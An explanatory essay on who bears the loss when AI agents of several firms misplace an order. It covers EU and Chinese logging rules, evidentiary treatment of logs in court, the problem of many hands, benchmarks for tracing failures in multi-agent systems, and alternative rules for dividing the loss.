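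A regulator can demand records without a contract or a lawsuit. The EU's AI Act distinguishes the *provider*, which develops an AI system and sells it under its own name, from the *deployer*, which uses it. Under Article 21, as reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 21 AI Act Cooperation with competent authorities*, providers of high-risk systems must give a national authority access to the logs they control on reasoned request. Deployers have a more general duty to cooperate.

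The Commission's AI Office supervises some systems itself, mainly those whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, lets the Office order these companies to give access to their systems and to retain data. Its officials may enter a company's premises, copy records and question staff, but only in the EU. If a supplier has no premises there, the Office has to rely on fines, daily penalties and the threat of restricting sales. B would answer to a national authority even if its agent were high-risk, because B only rents the agent.

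A regulator's access to B's log doesn't give A access to it. A can complain to the AI Office, but the Office may use what it collects under these powers only for the purposes of the AI Act, so it couldn't simply hand B's log to A for a damages claim. However, the Office must publish its decisions on violations, and A could cite one in court.

Firms can also admit an outside investigator voluntarily, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face intrusion. Borders matter much less if everyone involved agrees. METR wants such investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts and interview staff, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. But an investigator who depends on consent can't compel any of this, and a firm is most likely to agree when it expects the records to clear it.

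### What the EU AI Act requires

The Act's logging duties apply only to high-risk systems. These include systems for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and certain AI systems in products that Annex I covers, such as lifts and medical devices. An agent that orders ordinary goods falls into neither group, so the duties wouldn't apply to A's order. They would apply to agents that screened job applicants.

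| Provision | Who has the duty | What it requires | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 12 | The provider, when it designs the system | The system must be able to record events automatically | Over the system's lifetime |
| Article 19 | The provider | Keep the automatic logs under its control | As long as suits the system's purpose, and at least six months |
| Article 26(6) | The deployer | Keep the automatic logs under its control | As long as suits the system's purpose, and at least six months |

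Other laws, especially data protection laws, can change the six-month minimum. Financial institutions keep these logs as part of the records that financial law already requires.

*Article 12*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, does not specify most of what a log must contain. The system must record events that help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and that help the provider and deployer to monitor it. The article lists required fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. For other systems, a provider could argue that it complies without recording the content of messages to other firms' agents.

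Limiting the duty to logs under a firm's control also matters when a supplier hosts the agent and holds most of its logs. The European Commission's *Article 26*, which sets out the deployer's duties, does not require the deployer to get copies from the supplier.

The Digital Omnibus postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Systems already on the market by then are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A provider could therefore sell a recruitment agent in November 2027 and never have to follow the logging rules for it, as long as the design did not change significantly.

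Six months is also short compared with the time an investigation can take. The AI Office can penalise a violation up to five years after it happened. When a national authority asks it to take up a case, the Office has up to four months to say whether it will. A deployer that keeps its logs for only the minimum period could lawfully delete the relevant ones before anyone asks for them, unless the Office or a court has already ordered it to keep them.

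None of the Act's record-keeping provisions requires several deployers to keep a joint record, use a common identifier or make their logs compatible. The closest is Article 25, which requires the provider of a high-risk system and its component suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. The Omnibus adds fines for breaches. But Article 25 applies to firms that build one system together, not to firms whose separate systems interact. Similarly, a deployer must report a serious incident to its provider, then to any importer or distributor and the authorities, but not to the other firms whose agents took part.

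China's logging rules are broader than the EU's but no more helpful for joining logs across organisations. Since 2017, its Cybersecurity Law has required network operators to keep network logs for at least six months, which covers most organisations that run a network, whether or not they use AI. The national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, also calls for logs of system and user activity in services based on large models. In 2026 the national computer emergency response centre recommended complete audit logs for OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent program. That recommendation is about agents, whereas the EU's duties depend on what a system is used for. But it is only advice, and like the EU rules, it leaves each organisation with its own log.

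### What a log proves in court

If A obtains B's log, it still has to persuade a judge that the file is genuine. Rule 902(14) of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, in force since December 2017, makes this easier for copied data. A qualified person, such as a forensic technician, hashes the original file and the copy, and certifies that the hashes match. The court can then accept the copy as authentic without the technician testifying. Rule 902(13) allows a similar certificate for records generated by a reliable electronic system. The other side must have notice and a fair opportunity to challenge either certificate.

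"Authentic" has a narrow meaning here. If C's technician certifies a copy of C's log, the matching hashes show that the copy is identical to the file on C's computer that day. They don't show that the quantity in the entry is right, and C still needs a witness's summary from the time of the order to rule out earlier changes. The committee that drafted the rules gives the example of a certified web page. The certificate can establish that the page existed, but the defendant can still argue that somebody else wrote it.

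Under amendments the EU adopted in 2024, courts will presume that entries in a *qualified electronic ledger* are intact and in the right order. Only a trust service provider approved by a national authority can run one. The presumption could save A an argument about whether somebody had tampered with the record, but it does not cover whether the entries are true.

Trusting a computer's records too readily can lead to wrongful convictions. Courts in England presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. Between 1999 and 2015, UK courts convicted more than 900 people who ran local post offices, in cases that relied on figures from Horizon, the Post Office's accounting software. The software had errors, and staff of Fujitsu, which supplied it, could change branch accounts remotely. The defendants could hardly prove this, because the Post Office and Fujitsu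 had the technical records. The Post Office also brought most of the prosecutions itself. In 2024 Parliament passed a law that overturned hundreds of the convictions.

### When the log is missing

Suppose B deletes its log of the order after A threatens to sue. Under Rule 37(e) of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a court can act if B should have preserved the data for a lawsuit, failed to take reasonable steps to do so, and lost data that A can't get elsewhere. If the loss harms A's case, the court can order measures to repair the harm, such as letting A tell the jury about the loss. The court can tell the jury to presume the log was unfavourable to B, or rule for A outright, only if B intended to deprive A of the evidence; even gross carelessness isn't enough.

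The rule does little about poor logging. If B deleted the entries on a normal schedule before anybody could foresee a dispute, it broke no duty to preserve them. If B's software never recorded the retry with the wrong quantity, B had no entry to preserve, and US courts don't generally require a firm to create evidence for a future opponent. A firm that records very little can therefore be safer than one that records everything and later deletes a damaging entry. If A has a signed copy of the missing message, the court may not need to punish B, because A can prove its case with the copy.

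Arbitrators have more freedom. Many tribunals follow the International Bar Association's evidence rules. Under these rules, if a party fails to produce a document and gives no satisfactory explanation, arbitrators may infer that the document would hurt that party's case. The rules don't require proof of intent. A contract between A and B could adopt these rules and also list the entries that B must create, which would cover the missing retry.

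### The problem of many hands

Even with every log in evidence, several firms may have contributed to the loss. In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the *problem of many hands*: so many officials contribute to government decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible. He rejected blaming only whoever is in charge, because that person may not have known what was happening, and blaming everyone equally, because individuals can then hide in the group. He preferred to judge each official by what they contributed and whether they acted in ignorance or under compulsion.

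The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computers in 1996. One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. The causes included programming errors, inadequate testing, and the lack of safety devices that earlier models had. Nissenbaum recommended clearer standards of care for software developers. For some software she also proposed *strict liability*, under which the producer pays for harm even if nobody proves it was careless. But she warned that compensation is different from accountability, since a firm can pay without anyone explaining what went wrong.

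A good log can show that A's agent asked for 500, that B's agent ordered 5,000 and that C's agent accepted the order without questioning it. Deciding whether C should have questioned it requires a standard for how a careful supplier treats an unusually large order.

### Can software find the agent at fault?

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models can find the source of a failure when they have the whole log. It introduced Who&When, a benchmark of failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. Each log has labels for the responsible agent and the *decisive* step, the earliest error whose correction would have made the task succeed. The best method at the time identified the agent in 53.5% of cases but the step in only 14.2%. Some methods did worse than random guessing.

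Results have since improved a good deal. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to map which steps relied on which earlier ones, flag suspicious steps, trace their effects and then choose the decisive error. On the 184 failed runs in Who&When, the best version identified the agent responsible in 72.3% of cases and the exact step in 52.7%. It came within three steps in 71.7%. The same underlying model found the exact step in 17.9% of cases when it read the whole log at once.

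DeFA scores higher on a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, with 85.4% for the agent and 80.3% for the step on selected text logs. *ReCast* (2026) explains that the benchmark's makers took successful runs, inserted one error into each and kept those that then failed. They collected 12,326 failed runs, and they know which step caused each failure because they inserted the errors.

But inserted errors may also be easier to spot. A method that read the whole log at once found the right step in 69.7% of the Pro runs, compared with 17.9% on the original benchmark. Some of that difference may come from the cleaner labels. A real dispute is probably closer to the original benchmark, where the failures occurred naturally. Length can be a problem too. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that two methods that analyse a log's structure, including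 the paper's own, identified the responsible agent less accurately on some longer logs.

It also matters whether an agent made an error or passed one on. In an example from *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026), a program correctly identifies Braintree and Honolulu as the US presidents' birthplaces that are farthest apart. The next agent misreads the result as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake ends up in the final answer. The paper's method examines selected handovers to determine whether the receiving agent introduced, inherited or repaired an error. On 1,228 failed runs in five groups, it located the faulty step at least as accurately as any of the seven other strategies tested. It was 2.2 to 11.1 percentage points more accurate than reading the whole log at once.

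These tools could help an investigator decide where to look first, but they aren't accurate enough to determine who pays. Even DeFA's best version identified the wrong agent in more than a quarter of the Who&When cases. The experiments also gave the software the whole log, which A, B and C don't have. Signed handovers would show where the order's quantity changed without relying on a model's judgement.

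If C had telephoned A to check the quantity, the order would also have come out right. But B's error came earlier, so B alone would be at fault under the benchmark's definition of a decisive error. If giving B an unlimited authority counts as an error, though, the earliest error was A's. The answer therefore depends on which steps count as errors, which a log can't show. A court can also divide a loss among several firms, while the benchmarks allow only one decisive step.

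### Who pays for the extra 4,500 units?

B changed the quantity, so it is the obvious firm to pay for the loss. Its best defence is probably that the other firms could have prevented it.

C may have had a duty to query the order. Under US contract law, a party can sometimes escape a contract it made by mistake if the other side had reason to know of the mistake. If B had never ordered more than 600 units, an order for 5,000 might give C such a reason. Whose knowledge counts is less clear when programs make the contract. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal considered trades that two firms' software had made at about 250 times the market price of a cryptocurrency. Nobody disputed what the software had done. The majority looked at what the winning side's programmer had known and let the trades stand. Those programs followed fixed rules, so a court might take a different view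 of an agent that wrote "this quantity looks wrong" in its log and then accepted the order.

A may have given B too much authority. Kolt applies the law of agency, which governs people who act on others' behalf, to AI agents. He asks whether an AI agent told to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform may use any platform it likes, or whether the instruction has unstated limits. B, the firm, would be the legal agent in this order, because its software isn't a legal person. If A had told C that B could buy on A's behalf, without mentioning a limit, A might have to pay C for all 5,000 units and then try to recover the money from B. If A's signed authority had a limit of 500 and C had received a copy, C could hardly claim to have believed that B could order more.

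Suppose C takes back the extra units and resells them, which leaves a loss of 12,000 euros. The three firms could divide it under different rules, with these invented results:

| Rule | What somebody has to establish | Who might bear the 12,000 euros |
|---|---|---|
| By fault | What each firm did, and how careful it should have been | B 8,400, C 2,400 and A 1,200 |
| By contract | What the firms agreed beforehand | B 5,000, if its terms limit its liability to that amount, and A 7,000 |
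| By missing record | Which firm can't produce a signed message for the quantity it acted on | B 12,000 |

A fault rule is fairest if the facts are clear, because it can take account of C's silence and A's loose instructions. But lawyers and experts could easily cost more than 12,000 euros, and different judges might choose different shares. A contract is cheaper and more predictable, but it favours whoever had the stronger bargaining position.

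A missing-record rule needs much less investigation. B has a signed request for 500 but no record entitling it to order 5,000, so B pays. If B had ordered 500 and C had misread it, C would have no signed order for 5,000 and would pay instead. The rule also removes the advantage of keeping minimal logs, because a firm with no record loses. The EU already has rules of this type for consumers. Under its Payment Services Directive of 2015, if a customer denies having authorised a payment, the bank must prove that the payment went through the proper checks. The bank's record that somebody used the card isn't necessarily enough. Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, a court must presume that a product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence when required to by the court, though the defendant can rebut the presumption. The directive covers software placed on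 the market after 9 December 2026, but only for harm to individuals, so A couldn't use it for a business loss.

A missing-record rule can also produce the wrong answer. If A's agent really did ask for 5,000 in an unrecorded chat, B would have to pay for doing what A wanted, and A could exploit this. To protect itself, B would need to refuse any unsigned change, which is sensible for large orders but a nuisance for small ones. The rule would also be hard on a small firm that lost its records in a fire or a cyberattack. A fairer version would let a firm without the record use other evidence, such as its trading partners' copies. The firms would also have to agree in advance which of them must keep which message, or nobody could tell whose record was missing.
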